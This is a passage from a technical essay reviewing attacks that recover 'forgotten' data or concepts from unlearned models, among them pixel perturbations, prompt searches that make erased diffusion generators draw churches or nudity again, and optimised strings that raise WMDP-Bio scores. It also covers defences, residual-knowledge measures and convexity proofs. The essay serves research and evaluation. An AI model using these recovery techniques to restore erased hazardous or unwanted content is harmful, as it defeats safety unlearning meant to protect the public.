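The 2025 and 2026 versions of the paper report different results for some class experiments. For random labelling on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, the recovery rate was 56.02% in the 2025 version and 26.64% in the 2026 version. Chance could account for much of this difference. The 2026 figure is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 18.28 percentage points, so 56.02% is about 1.6 standard deviations above it. The 2025 version reports no spread, and its figures may come from single runs.

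The original CIFAR-10 classifier has a test accuracy of 94.13% in both versions, which suggests that Xuan and Li kept it and repeated only the unlearning and the attack. They may also have changed the unlearning settings or the number of attack steps. The results for individual images are identical in both versions, so they probably did not rerun those experiments.

The results also vary too much to rank the two best methods. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, random labelling averages 5.82% with a standard deviation of 5.23 points, and SalUn averages 7.13% with a standard deviation of 9.59 points. The standard deviation for ℓ1-sparse is only 0.41 points, so it fails consistently across seeds.

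### Filling in masked pictures

In the second group of experiments, a network called a masked autoencoder fills in masked pictures. After unlearning, the network should produce grey or noisy patches for pictures in the forget set and still complete the others. Xuan and Li tested two unlearning methods on ImageNet pictures, SalUn and I2I, the second of which was made for image-to-image models. The attack perturbs the masked picture.

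They report the total difference between the unlearned and original models' outputs over all 150,528 colour values in a picture. Dividing by that number gives the average difference per value, on the scale from 0 to 255:

| Method | Retained pictures, no attack | Forgotten pictures, no attack | Forgotten pictures, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I2I | 0.43 | 7.58 | 0.32 |
| SalUn | 1.43 | 18.54 | 1.61 |

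With I2I, the attack brought the unlearned model's outputs on forgotten pictures closer to the original model's than its outputs on retained pictures were without an attack. The attack also reduced the distance from the original on retained pictures, from 0.43 to 0.28, so it corrects small differences between the models as well as undoing the unlearning.

These figures are distances from the original output, so they are easier to compare with the definition than the classifier results are. They are averages over pictures, but that is enough to establish a failure. If the average distance is 0.32, at least one picture has a distance of 0.32 or less, so the model fails at any tolerance of 0.32 or more.

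The 2025 version also reports the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the overall statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones. On the forget set, the FID was 103.38 for the original model and over 300 after either unlearning method. For one of the methods, the attack reduced it to 114.16 with a budget of 8/255 and to 110.29 with no limit, so a small perturbation was enough for nearly all of the recovery. But FID describes a whole collection of pictures, so a low score does not show that the model reproduced any particular one.

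### Searching for prompts

Models that generate pictures from text need a different search, because a prompt consists of separate words or word fragments (tokens) and an attacker cannot make one slightly brighter. For these models, Xuan and Li adopt UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack from Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*

The models are diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise in steps. UnlearnDiffAtk starts with a target picture that shows the forgotten concept, such as a church. It adds known noise to the picture and asks the unlearned model to estimate that noise, given a prompt. The more accurate the estimate, the better the prompt fits the picture. The search therefore looks for the prompt c′ that minimises

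E ‖ε − ε_u(x_t, c′)‖²

where ε is the noise that the attacker added, x_t is the noisy picture and ε_u is the unlearned model's estimate. The average is over random noise and different amounts of it. The attacker puts three new tokens in front of the original prompt for objects and artistic styles, or five for broader concepts such as nudity. The search uses gradients, as before, but its projection step turns the result back into real tokens.

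Unlike Xuan and Li's general formula, UnlearnDiffAtk compares the unlearned model's noise estimate with the true noise, so it does not need the original model. Another attack, P4D, compares the two models' estimates, which takes more computation. Zhang, Jia and colleagues found that UnlearnDiffAtk usually did at least as well as P4D. It also worked when the target picture came from a different version of the generator, with the success rate for churches unchanged at 60%.

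A prompt counts as a success if a separate image classifier recognises the forgotten concept in the new picture. With ESD, a method that erases concepts from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 14% of 50 church prompts produced a church without an attack, and 60% did with the attack. For garbage trucks, the attack raised the rate from 2% to 24% with ESD and from 40% to 98% with another method, Forget-Me-Not.

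Three tokens can hold very little information about a picture, so the details of the church must come mostly from the model. A hidden copy of the answer in the input is therefore much less of a concern than with an unlimited pixel perturbation. The model may still be assembling a church from what it knows about towers, windows and other buildings.

Xuan and Li ran the attack on seven unlearning methods and five concepts, and recorded how often it succeeded and how many steps it needed. They allowed up to 100 steps, compared with 40 in the original experiments. Against ESD, they report success rates of 76% for churches and 44% for garbage trucks, up from 60% and 24%. They used unlearned models that Zhang, Jia and colleagues had published, so the longer search is the most likely reason for the increase, although other settings may have differed. A limit of 40 is still in use, for instance in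 *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), so success rates there are not directly comparable with Xuan and Li's.

Running a new search for every picture takes a lot of computation. *ReLAPSe* (Kolton, Marzol and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to write the prompts. The model is rewarded for how much its prompt improves the noise estimate over an empty prompt, which isolates the text's contribution. Once trained, it can write prompts for new targets without a new search, and it recovered nudity, styles and objects from several unlearned generators. A generator that resists one kind of search may therefore still fail under another.

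### Two defences

The 2025 version of Xuan and Li's paper also tries two ways to resist the attack. Adversarial unlearning adapts a training method from Mądry and colleagues, who attack a network during its training and then train it on the attacked images. Here, the training procedure runs the recovery attack on the forgotten images and applies the unlearning loss, L, to both the unaltered and the attacked versions:

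minimise over f_u: E[L(f_u(x)) + max over δ of L(f_u(x + δ))]

The attack approximately solves the inner maximisation, and Xuan and Li added it to random labelling. The table compares the results with those for ordinary random labelling, using figures from the 2026 version, which reports standard deviations.

| Labels recovered (%) | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 5.82 ± 5.23 | 26.64 ± 18.28 |
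| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 1.44 | 16.98 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 51.53 ± 3.62 | 80.50 ± 3.08 |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 20.28 | 27.32 |

The benefit on CIFAR-10 is uncertain, because 16.98% is a large improvement on the 56.02% in the 2025 version but is within one standard deviation of the later average. The improvement on CIFAR-100 is far larger than the spread between runs and came without a loss of test accuracy, which was 71.15%, compared with an average of 69.96% for ordinary random labelling.

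Even so, none of the four adversarial results meets the robust condition, because the attack recovered some labels in each case. The test also used the same attack as the training, so it doesn't show how well the models would resist a different one. Running the attack during training takes a lot of computation, especially with a large forget set.

Purification cleans the inputs without changing the unlearned model. Every image first passes through a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The rebuilt image loses fine detail, which may include the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who did not know about the autoencoder recovered no labels from a SalUn model at either budget. Against a fine-tuned model, the attack raised accuracy on the forgotten images only from 4.86% to 5.40% at a budget of 16/255.

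An attacker who knows about the autoencoder can include it in the gradient calculation. Against the fine-tuned model, this attacker recovered 99.98% of the labels at 8/255, so the defence gave almost no protection. The 2025 paper nevertheless describes robustness as generally improved in both cases. Against SalUn, the attacker recovered 0.66% at 8/255 and 10.38% at 16/255, but SalUn was already one of the two most resistant methods on CIFAR-10 without purification. The autoencoder also slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images, and anyone who holds the model's weights can run the model without it.

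## Would a model that never saw the data pass?

A retrained model never saw the forget set, so it should pass any good test of whether the data is gone. It passed when Xuan and Li removed whole classes, and their attack recovered none of the labels, but it failed when they removed individual photographs at random.

The forget sets in this second experiment contained 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, 5,000 from CIFAR-100 and 10,000 from Tiny-ImageNet. The table shows the percentage of images that the retrained model labelled correctly.

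| Data set | Ordinary test images | Forgotten images, no attack | Forgotten images, attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.34 | 93.78 | 99.98 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.92 | 72.72 | 99.92 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 61.81 | 60.17 | 99.97 |

Under attack, the CIFAR-10 model correctly labeled all but one of the 5,000 forgotten photographs. If a correct label counts as recovery, the model fails the robust condition.

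### Why the labels come back

The first two columns are nearly equal because the retrained model recognises the forgotten photographs by generalising from the retain set, even though it was not trained on them.

The last column reflects the attacker's knowledge of the right answers, not the model's generalisation. On Tiny-ImageNet, the retrained model mislabelled nearly 4,000 of the forgotten images, but only three still had a wrong label after the attack. The attacker had the right answers because the search targeted the original model's output. Such a search can easily push an ordinary network towards a label it has learned to use. A similar search worked even on Tao and colleagues' untrained network, which had learned nothing that could supply the answers.

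Xuan and Li's detectors, which use a model's outputs to predict whether an image was in its training data, gave false alarms for the same reason. The retrained model had not trained on any of the forgotten CIFAR-10 images, but the detectors flagged 86% of them as its training data before the attack and 98% under attack.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Xuan and Li concede that retraining "still lacks sufficient robustness" for individual photographs, but they also call it the best of the six methods. The attack results do not support that ranking. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, all six recovery rates are between 99.96% and 100%, and random labelling did better than retraining by one image.

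The 2026 version infers from the class experiments that the weaknesses are intrinsic to the unlearning methods. This is reasonable for classes, where retraining resisted the attack and the rest did not, but for individual photographs, retraining was as vulnerable as the other methods.

### Prompts that contain the answer

For generators, Xuan and Li's condition covers every possible input. A language model that can follow instructions will always fail it, because one allowed input is an instruction to repeat the forgotten passage, followed by the passage itself. The output then matches the original model's exactly, so the smallest reachable difference is zero. A retrained model fails in the same way, and so does even a model whose training ended before anyone wrote the passage.

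A prompt can also bring back knowledge without containing the answer. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a new task or concept from its prompt. Suppose a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is a big striped animal that gallops. Even if its developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly, a user can write that a "tiger" is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again.

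In symbols, the user looks for a context c that makes

f_u(c, x) ≈ f(x)

for the forgotten inputs x. To block this by unlearning alone, the developer would also have to remove "big" and "striped", and the model would then lose its knowledge of zebras. Shumailov and colleagues point out that even exact unlearning does not help, since no unlearning method can remove a concept more thoroughly than never training on it. Their case rests on examples and not on an experiment, but it needs only a model that learns well from its prompt. They limit the argument to content control and leave privacy aside.

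In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with the records of many similar people. A user enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers something sensitive about the person's health. It does so by combining facts from the prompt with patterns learned from other people, without using the deleted records.

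### Attacks that teach

An attack on a language model may therefore supply the knowledge it appears to recover. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examined whether this undermines common tests. One test uses WMDP-Bio, a set of fewer than 1,300 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, each with four options. Earlier researchers had searched for a 100-token string to put before every question. With it, an unlearned model's accuracy reached nearly 55%, although the search had used fewer than ten questions.

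Feng and colleagues compared the information in the answers with the capacity of the string. Naming one of four options takes 2 bits, so the answers to 55% of the questions take about

1,300 × 0.55 × 2 = 1,430 bits.

Each token is one of about 32,000, so the string can hold

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

The string has room for every answer the model got right, and fewer would be enough for the same 55% score. Storing 40% of the answers takes only 1,040 bits, and guessing would get a quarter of the rest right.

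However, the calculation does not prove that the string contained the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the rest. But it tried to bring the unlearned model's internal activity closer to the original model's, so some information could have come from the original model.

Feng and colleagues therefore tried to create the effect on purpose. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted them. They then used seven of the questions to search for a string on this overfitted model, and gave the string to the ordinary model. The ordinary model's accuracy on the whole test rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

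The ordinary version had not unlearned anything, so the string could not have been reversing unlearning. An evaluator who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the unlearning had been shallow. The string may have carried answers from the overfitted model, but it may instead have helped the ordinary model use knowledge it already had or handle multiple-choice questions better.

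The format of the questions makes a large difference. Given an optimised string, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable of the letters A to D as its answer, but 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. If the string had restored the knowledge, the written answers should have improved much more than they did.

In another experiment, Feng and colleagues used a model that could not have known the answers. TOFU is a set of questions about 200 invented authors, and the researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions about each one. They trained Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of these questions. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly, so it must have picked up some regularity in how the questions or answers were written.

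That explanation requires all ten questions about an author to be on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the model could have learned about the author during training. Feng and colleagues do describe the questions as being about different people. If no author was on both sides, brief training on a retain set can improve answers about a forget set without restoring any memory of it.

They recommend that evaluators state an "injection budget", a limit on how much information an attack may add. This would give generators the kind of limit that Xuan and Li's condition has only for classifiers. They also recommend a test for memorisation that divides the length of a text by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it:

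compression ratio = length of the text / length of the shortest prompt

If a ten-token prompt produces a particular 200-token passage, most of the passage must have come from the model, but the model may have produced it by generalising. Almost any capable language model will list the whole numbers from one to a thousand in response to a short request, whether or not that exact list was in its training data. To rule out generalisation, an evaluator has to know what a model that never saw the text would do with the same prompt.

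### Residual knowledge

Hsu and colleagues build this comparison into their measure for classifiers. They perturb a forgotten photograph x at random and give each altered copy to both the unlearned model, f_u, and a retrained model, written here as f_ret. If y is the photograph's label, its residual knowledge is

K(x, r) = Pr[f_u(x + δ) = y] / Pr[f_ret(x + δ) = y]

Suppose the retrained model labels 75 of 100 altered copies correctly and the unlearned model labels 90 correctly. The ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, so the unlearned model recognises the copies 20% more often than a model that never saw the photograph. If both models recognise 95 copies, the ratio is 1, and the high recognition rate does not count against the unlearned model. A ratio below 1 means the unlearned model recognises the copies less often than the retrained one. Hsu and colleagues average the ratios over the whole forget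 set.

The ratio has no finite value when the retrained model recognises none of the copies. This usually happens when the forget set is a whole class, so the measure is better suited to individual photographs.

Two models can also have a ratio of 1 without being the same, although Hsu and colleagues write that they can't. Each model can recognise 80 of 100 copies without recognising the same 80, and the two can then disagree on as many as 40. Hsu and colleagues also derive a minimum amount of disagreement from the ratio. For two identical models that each recognise 80% of the copies, their formula gives 16%, when the true figure is zero. The derivation treats the two models' answers as independent, even though both models receive the same copies.

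### How many photographs leave a trace?

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the forget set contained 2,000 photographs, half of one class. Hsu and colleagues report that after unlearning with noisy gradient descent, 7.10% of them, or about 140, had a ratio above 1 at a perturbation size of 0.028. This method continues training on the retain set and adds random noise to each step. The share was 6.95% at 0.031 and highest at 0.019, at 9.30%. On a much smaller data set, with 100 forgotten photographs and a different unlearning method, the share reached 48%.

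The perturbation sizes here are standard deviations of the random noise added to each colour value, not budgets in the earlier sense. At a standard deviation of 0.03, noise on 3,072 values typically has a Euclidean size of about 1.7.

The 7% figure probably leaves out some of the clearest cases. Hsu and colleagues report that with no noise, no photograph had a ratio above 1. But the unlearned model mislabelled 13.6% of the forgotten photographs, the retrained model mislabelled 10.2%, and the two gave different answers on 18.4%. For all three figures to hold, the unlearned model must have been right and the retrained model wrong on at least 96 photographs. Their ratios have a zero in the denominator, so the count seems to have excluded them.

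It is also unclear how much of the 7% is due to chance. Two models retrained with different random seeds will have different recognition rates on some photographs, and on average each will have the higher rate on half of those. One of them would then have a ratio above 1 for part of the forget set, even though neither trained on any of it. To attribute the 7% to traces of the forgotten data, researchers would need the same figure for a pair of retrained models.

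### Training against perturbed copies

Hsu and colleagues propose a method called RURK to remove residual knowledge. It continues training the original model and minimises

L = (average loss on the retain set) − λ · (average loss on perturbed copies of the forgotten photographs)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the perturbed copies wrong, and λ sets the strength of that reward. In principle, RURK searches for copies that the model still recognises, but in the main experiments it saves time by adding random noise to each photograph instead. The code also includes a separate penalty for recognising the unaltered photographs.

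On CIFAR-10, RURK came closest to the retrained model on an average of four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test images, and resistance to an attack that tries to identify training data. Its average gap was 2.65 percentage points, compared with 2.71 for the next best method, NegGrad+. That difference is negligible, given that two of RURK's four results had standard deviations above 2 points. On ImageNet-100, a larger dataset, RURK mislabelled 11.62% of the forgotten images, compared with 12.62% for the retrained model.

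NegGrad+ also raises the loss on the forgotten photographs, but only on the unaltered ones. It left more residual knowledge than RURK, which Hsu and colleagues take as evidence that the perturbed copies helped. But RURK also weighted the unaltered photographs at 0.03, compared with 0.001 in NegGrad+, and weighted the perturbed copies at only 0.00045. The much larger weight on the unaltered photographs could explain the difference in residual knowledge.

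The next table shows the percentage of forgotten CIFAR-10 photographs that each model labelled correctly as the random noise increased.

| Noise level | Original | Retrained | Noisy gradient descent | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 89.8 | 86.4 | 88.9 |
| 0.0125 | 99.4 | 85.2 | 49.9 | 76.7 |
| 0.0314 | 83.4 | 73.3 | 9.1 | 38.1 |

Without noise, RURK is within a percentage point of the retrained model. At the highest noise level, it recognises the photographs about half as often. Its answers at that level differ from the retrained model's on 53% of the copies, compared with 26% for the original model, so by that measure the original model is closer to the retrained one than RURK is.

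Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 more tolerable than one above it, because it means the model has lost its ability to recognise the photographs. That is reasonable if the aim is to prevent recognition, but if the aim is to remove the data's influence, unusually poor recognition is also a trace of the data. Someone could test the model on slightly noisy copies of the forgotten photographs and of similar ones, notice that it recognises the forgotten ones unusually badly, and infer that someone had asked for their deletion.

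In the table, random noise lowered the retrained model's recognition rate from 89.8% to 73.3%, whereas Xuan and Li's adversarial search raised their retrained model's rate to nearly 100%. A ratio based on random noise therefore gives little information about the worst perturbation in the ball.

To compare worst cases, one would run the same search separately on the unlearned model and the retrained model. At a budget of 8/255, this would reveal nothing about individual photographs, because the search succeeds almost every time on both models. A difference could appear at a smaller budget, or in the size of the smallest perturbation that restores the label. Hsu and colleagues suggest that this size may indicate whether a photograph was in the training data.

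### Is disagreement inevitable?

Hsu and colleagues also present a theorem that they describe as proof that an unlearned and a retrained model will inevitably disagree near some inputs in high dimensions. It treats each input as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions. It assumes that the models satisfy (ε, β)-unlearning and that they give the same answer on at most half of the sphere's surface. The conclusion is that the models disagree at a given point, or somewhere within distance r of it, with a probability of at least

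[2β/(1 − e^−ε)] · {1 − O(√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)r²/2))}

The O stands for an unspecified constant factor. The part in curly brackets is at most 1, so the guaranteed probability cannot exceed 2β/(1 − e^−ε). With ε = 1 and β = 0.00001, this limit is about 0.00003, or one in 32,000. Even if the theorem were correct, such a small probability would not make disagreement inevitable.

The geometric step of the proof is sound. In high dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface lies close to any region that covers half of it, and the proof already assumes that the models disagree on at least half the surface. With d = 3,072 and r = 0.1, all but about one ten-millionth of the surface is within distance r of a point where they disagree. That is a much stronger result than 0.00003, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to unlearning.

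The result depends entirely on the assumption that the models disagree on at least half of the sphere. Hsu and colleagues write that this is easy to satisfy with more than two classes. It may well be true of the sphere as a whole, because most of its points resemble random noise, which two networks may classify differently. But photographs take up a tiny part of the sphere, so a result about most of its points may not apply to them. On the unaltered forgotten photographs from CIFAR-10, RURK and the retrained model disagreed only 15% of the time.

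The factor 2β/(1 − e^−ε) enters the proof by mistake. A first lemma considers models that one procedure produces more than e^(2ε) times as often as the other, and proves that the probability of drawing one is at most 2β/(1 − e^−ε). A later lemma then treats this upper bound as the actual probability, which could be zero.

The later lemma also leaves out the probability that two different models give different answers to x. That probability can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and leaving it out makes the lower bound too high.

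A simple check confirms that the theorem cannot be right as stated. If ε and β are both 0.00001, the factor is about 2. In high dimensions the part in curly brackets is close to 1, so the theorem would put a lower limit of about 2 on the probability of disagreement, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1.

Hsu and colleagues also write that the models cannot disagree when ε and β are both zero. But those values mean exact unlearning, and even two retrained models can disagree about many inputs if their random seeds differ. Disagreement alone therefore does not show that forgotten data has left a trace. The measurements of residual knowledge do not depend on the theorem, but they need to account for this variation between models.

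### Choosing between the two criteria

Xuan and Li's criterion requires that the forgotten output not return, even if a model retrained without the data would produce it. Hsu and colleagues' criterion counts only recognition that exceeds the retrained model's.

The relative criterion is better for data deletion. When someone asks a developer to remove a photograph, the developer can at most produce a model that never trained on it. A test that such a model fails measures something other than deletion, and a developer could pass it only by making the model worse at recognising the photograph than if it had never seen it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a language model that may produce a particular phone number even after retraining without it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. The number's appearance alone is therefore not evidence that the developer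 kept the data.

The person may still be harmed, as in the example of the inferred health condition. But deleting that person's records cannot prevent the inference, because it relies on other people's records. Preventing it requires controlling what the model can output, whether or not the output is related to the deleted records.

For content control, the absolute criterion is better. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to stop producing Spiderman. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any copyrighted Spiderman images could still learn his appearance from photographs of people in Halloween costumes. They cite CommonCanvas, a generator trained without copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. Its training data included personal photographs that showed the character, and it can still draw him. Under the relative criterion, an unlearned generator could pass while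 still producing pictures of Spiderman, as long as a retrained one produced them equally often.

The developer could remove more, including the costumes, other comic-book heroes and anything red and blue. But then the retrained model would lose much that nobody meant to remove, and the result of the relative test would depend on how much the developer chose to remove.

The absolute criterion still needs a limit on the attack, because an unrestricted prompt can supply the content. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will have to filter prompts and outputs as well. Bogen and colleagues note that a filter that blocks Spiderman would probably need a description of him, even if the generator retained nothing about him.

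Some cases call for both criteria. Hsu and colleagues mention a customer who leaves a payment system that recognises faces or palms. The customer may want the company to remove the influence of the stored images, which the relative criterion addresses. The customer also needs the system to reject altered images of their face, whether or not a retrained system would have accepted them.

The relative criterion requires a retrained model, and a developer who had one could use it instead of the unlearned one. Researchers can use the comparison on small models to choose an unlearning method, but they then have to assume that the method will behave the same way on a model too large to retrain.

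## When does convexity turn a failed attack into a proof?

A successful recovery attack proves that the old output can be recovered, because anyone can run the unlearned model on the altered image and check. A failed attack usually doesn't prove that the model is robust, because a better search might have succeeded. However, Xuan and Li claim in the 2025 version of their paper that their attack gives a theoretical guarantee under ideal conditions, such as a convex objective. The 2026 version states more directly that the model is robust if the attacker finds the best perturbation for every forgotten example and the smallest difference still exceeds the tolerance.

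This follows from the definition of the smallest reachable difference. It is harder to know that a perturbation is the best one. Convexity makes this possible, but only if the right function is convex and we do a further calculation that is not part of the attack.

### Convex in the perturbation

During the attack, the weights, the photograph and the target all stay fixed, and only δ changes. The function that has to be convex is therefore

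h(δ) = d(f_u(x + δ), f(x)).

The set of allowed perturbations must also be convex. Every ball is convex, and the set stays convex if the attacker must also keep each colour value between 0 and 1, because the overlap of two convex sets is convex. A search over prompts is never a convex problem, whatever its objective, because the point halfway between two words is not a word.

A training loss that is convex in the weights does not guarantee that the distance between the two models' outputs is convex in the pixels. The two-pixel cat classifier from the earlier worked example has the form of a logistic regression, whose training loss is convex. The original model gave "cat" a probability of 0.9. When the unlearned model's score is −4, −2 or 0, its probability of "cat" is 0.02, 0.12 or 0.50, so its distance from 0.9 is 0.88, 0.78 or 0.40. If the distance were convex in the score, the middle value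 would be at most 0.64, the average of the other two. It is 0.78, so the distance is not convex in the score, or in the pixels.

If h and the ball are both convex, every local minimum is global. Suppose δ* is a local minimum but some other allowed perturbation, δ′, does better, so that h(δ′) < h(δ*). Then:

1. For every λ between 0 and 1, the point δ_λ = (1 − λ)δ* + λδ′ is in the ball, because the ball is convex.
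2. For λ > 0, h(δ_λ) ≤ (1 − λ)h(δ*) + λh(δ′) < h(δ*), because h is convex.
3. As λ shrinks towards 0, δ_λ comes as close as one likes to δ*, so there are better points right next to δ*, and it was not a local minimum after all.

### A linear model

The simplest convex case is a model that multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the unlearned model has weights w = (2, −1, 0.5). For the forgotten example x = (1, 1, 2), it outputs 2 − 1 + 1 = 2. The original model's output was 5, so the attacker has to raise the output by 3.

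A perturbation δ changes the output by w·δ = 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃, leaving a difference of |3 − w·δ|. This difference is convex in δ because any norm of a linear function plus a constant is convex (Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, *Convex Optimization*).

No search is necessary here. With a budget of r in the maximum norm, the attacker does best by moving every value the full distance r in the direction of its weight's sign. Lecture notes from MIT give the general result: the output moves by r times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 3.5, so

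m(x, r) = max(0, 3 − 3.5r).

With a tolerance of 1, the model is robust at a budget of 0.4, where m = 1.6, but not at 0.6, where m = 0.9. It is robust only at budgets below 2/3.5, or about 0.571.

The answer depends on the norm. In the Euclidean norm, the attacker does best by moving in the direction of w, which changes the output by r times the Euclidean length of w, which is about 2.29.

| Budget | m, maximum norm | m, Euclidean norm |
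|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 2.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.63 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.94 |

The Euclidean limit is about 0.873, so at a budget of 0.6 and the same tolerance, the model passes in the Euclidean norm but fails in the other.

With only three inputs, the attacker needs large changes. An image has many more inputs, so small changes to each can add up to a large effect. If a linear model has 3,072 weights with an average absolute size of 0.01, a perturbation of 8/255 to each input can move its output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.

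### Classifiers with linear scores

A linear classifier computes one such sum for each class and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. The Euclidean distance between lists of probabilities is generally not convex in the input, as the cat example showed. The KL divergence from the original output to the unlearned one is convex. Write q_k for the original model's probability of class k, which is fixed, and z_k for the unlearned model's score for that class. Then

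KL = Σ q_k ln q_k − Σ q_k z_k + ln Σ e^(z_k).

The first term does not depend on the perturbation. The scores are linear in δ, apart from a constant, so the second term is too. The third term is the log-sum-exp of the scores, which is convex in the scores and therefore in δ. The sum of the three terms is convex in δ, so any local minimum of this divergence is global.

The reversed divergence, from the unlearned output to the original one, is not convex in general, although it may be convex within a small enough ball. With two classes and an original probability of 0.9, it levels off at 0.11 as the score rises and at 2.30 as the score falls. A convex function on a whole line must grow without limit in at least one direction unless it is constant.

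Convexity is sufficient for a proof but not necessary. With two classes, the probability always rises with the score, so one can avoid the problem by turning the tolerance on the probabilities into a condition on the score. In the two-pixel example, an output within a Euclidean distance of 0.2 of the original needs a "cat" probability of at least 0.76, which requires a score of at least 1.14. The unaltered photograph scores −1, and a budget of 0.1 can add at most 8 × 0.1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2. The score therefore cannot exceed 1, so the model is provably robust at that tolerance.

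### Proving that the search has gone far enough

Even in a convex problem, an attacker can stop too early. In the linear model with a budget of 0.6, an attacker who changes each value by 0.1 in the right direction reduces the difference from 3 to 2.65. If the attacker stops there and reports that the output did not return to within 1 of the original, the report is accurate, but the model is not robust, because the smallest difference reachable within the budget is 0.9.

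A proof needs a lower bound, a number that h(δ) provably cannot go below anywhere in the ball. If the lower bound exceeds the tolerance, the model passes on that example. The gradient supplies one. A smooth convex function never drops below its tangent, so for the attacker's current perturbation δ and every other allowed perturbation δ′,

h(δ′) ≥ h(δ) + ∇h(δ)·(δ′ − δ).

The right-hand side is linear in δ′, and its smallest value over the ball is easy to find. Call the largest possible drop along the tangent G(δ):

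G(δ) = max over δ′ of size at most r of ∇h(δ)·(δ − δ′).

It follows that

min h ≥ h(δ) − G(δ).

G is the Frank–Wolfe gap. The name comes from a 1956 method for constrained optimisation, which Pokutta (2023), in *The Frank-Wolfe algorithm*, introduces along with this bound. The gap is zero exactly when δ is optimal. For the maximum norm, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, derive a formula for the equivalent gap in ordinary attacks, which maximise a loss. With the signs changed for a minimisation, it is

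G(δ) = r · ‖∇h(δ)‖₁ + ∇h(δ)·δ,

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The attack already computes the gradient at every step, so the bound costs almost nothing extra.

In the linear example, let h be half the squared error, ½(3 − w·δ)², with a budget of 0.4. Before any perturbation, h = ½ × 3² = 4.5. The gradient is −3w, whose absolute values sum to 10.5, so G = 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2. The bound is 4.5 − 4.2 = 0.3. If h is at least 0.3, the error is at least √0.6, or about 0.77. That is below the tolerance of 1, so the bound doesn't prove that the model passes, although it does.

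The table follows an attacker who changes every value by the same amount, each in the best direction.

| Change to each value | Difference found | h | G | Lower bound on h | Proved minimum difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 4.20 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 3.51 | 2.78 | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| 0.2 | 2.30 | 2.65 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 1.44 |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.60 |

At the optimum, the bound equals the true minimum, but the proof is available well before that. After a change of only 0.1, the attacker has reached a difference of 2.65, far from the best possible 1.6, but the bound already rules out anything below 1.21. The model therefore passes at a tolerance of 1, and the attacker can stop.

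The bound also depends on how one measures the error. If h is the plain difference |3 − w·δ| instead of half its square, it is linear over the whole ball and coincides with its tangent at the starting point, so the first calculation gives the exact answer, 3 − 0.4 × 3.5 = 1.6. With half the squared error and a budget of 0.6, the same calculation gives 4.5 − 6.3 = −1.8, which is useless as a lower bound because a squared error can never be negative.

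Xuan and Li's claim is correct for a convex problem if the attacker calculates such a bound and it exceeds the tolerance for every forgotten example. Their attack takes steps of a fixed size, which can repeatedly overshoot a minimum without reaching it. Neither the number of steps nor a lack of further progress proves that the attack has reached the minimum.

Xuan and Li acknowledge that the problem is typically not convex. For a neural network, the function can drop below its tangent, so h − G is no longer a lower bound. Wang and colleagues use the gap on networks only to measure how well a search has converged. When they attacked a small network on CIFAR-10, the network most often misclassified the images with the lowest gaps. Even so, a gap of zero may mean only that the search has reached a local minimum.

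### Proving that a label cannot come back

When recovery means getting the old label back, the proof can take the form of a few inequalities. Chan (2020) writes the condition for a linear classifier to choose a particular class as a list of inequalities requiring that no other class have a higher score. These are linear in the input, and the limits on the perturbation, −r ≤ δᵢ ≤ r for every colour value, are linear too. Finding a δ that satisfies them all is therefore a linear programme, a type of convex problem that reliable software can solve. If no such δ exists, the software can also return a short proof of that.

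Suppose the forgotten label is "cat" and the unlearned model gives both "dog" and "ship" a score 1 point higher. The attacker can change two pixels, by amounts a and b, with these effects:

- the dog's lead over the cat becomes 1 − 10a − 2b;
- the ship's lead over the cat becomes 1 + 10a − 2b.

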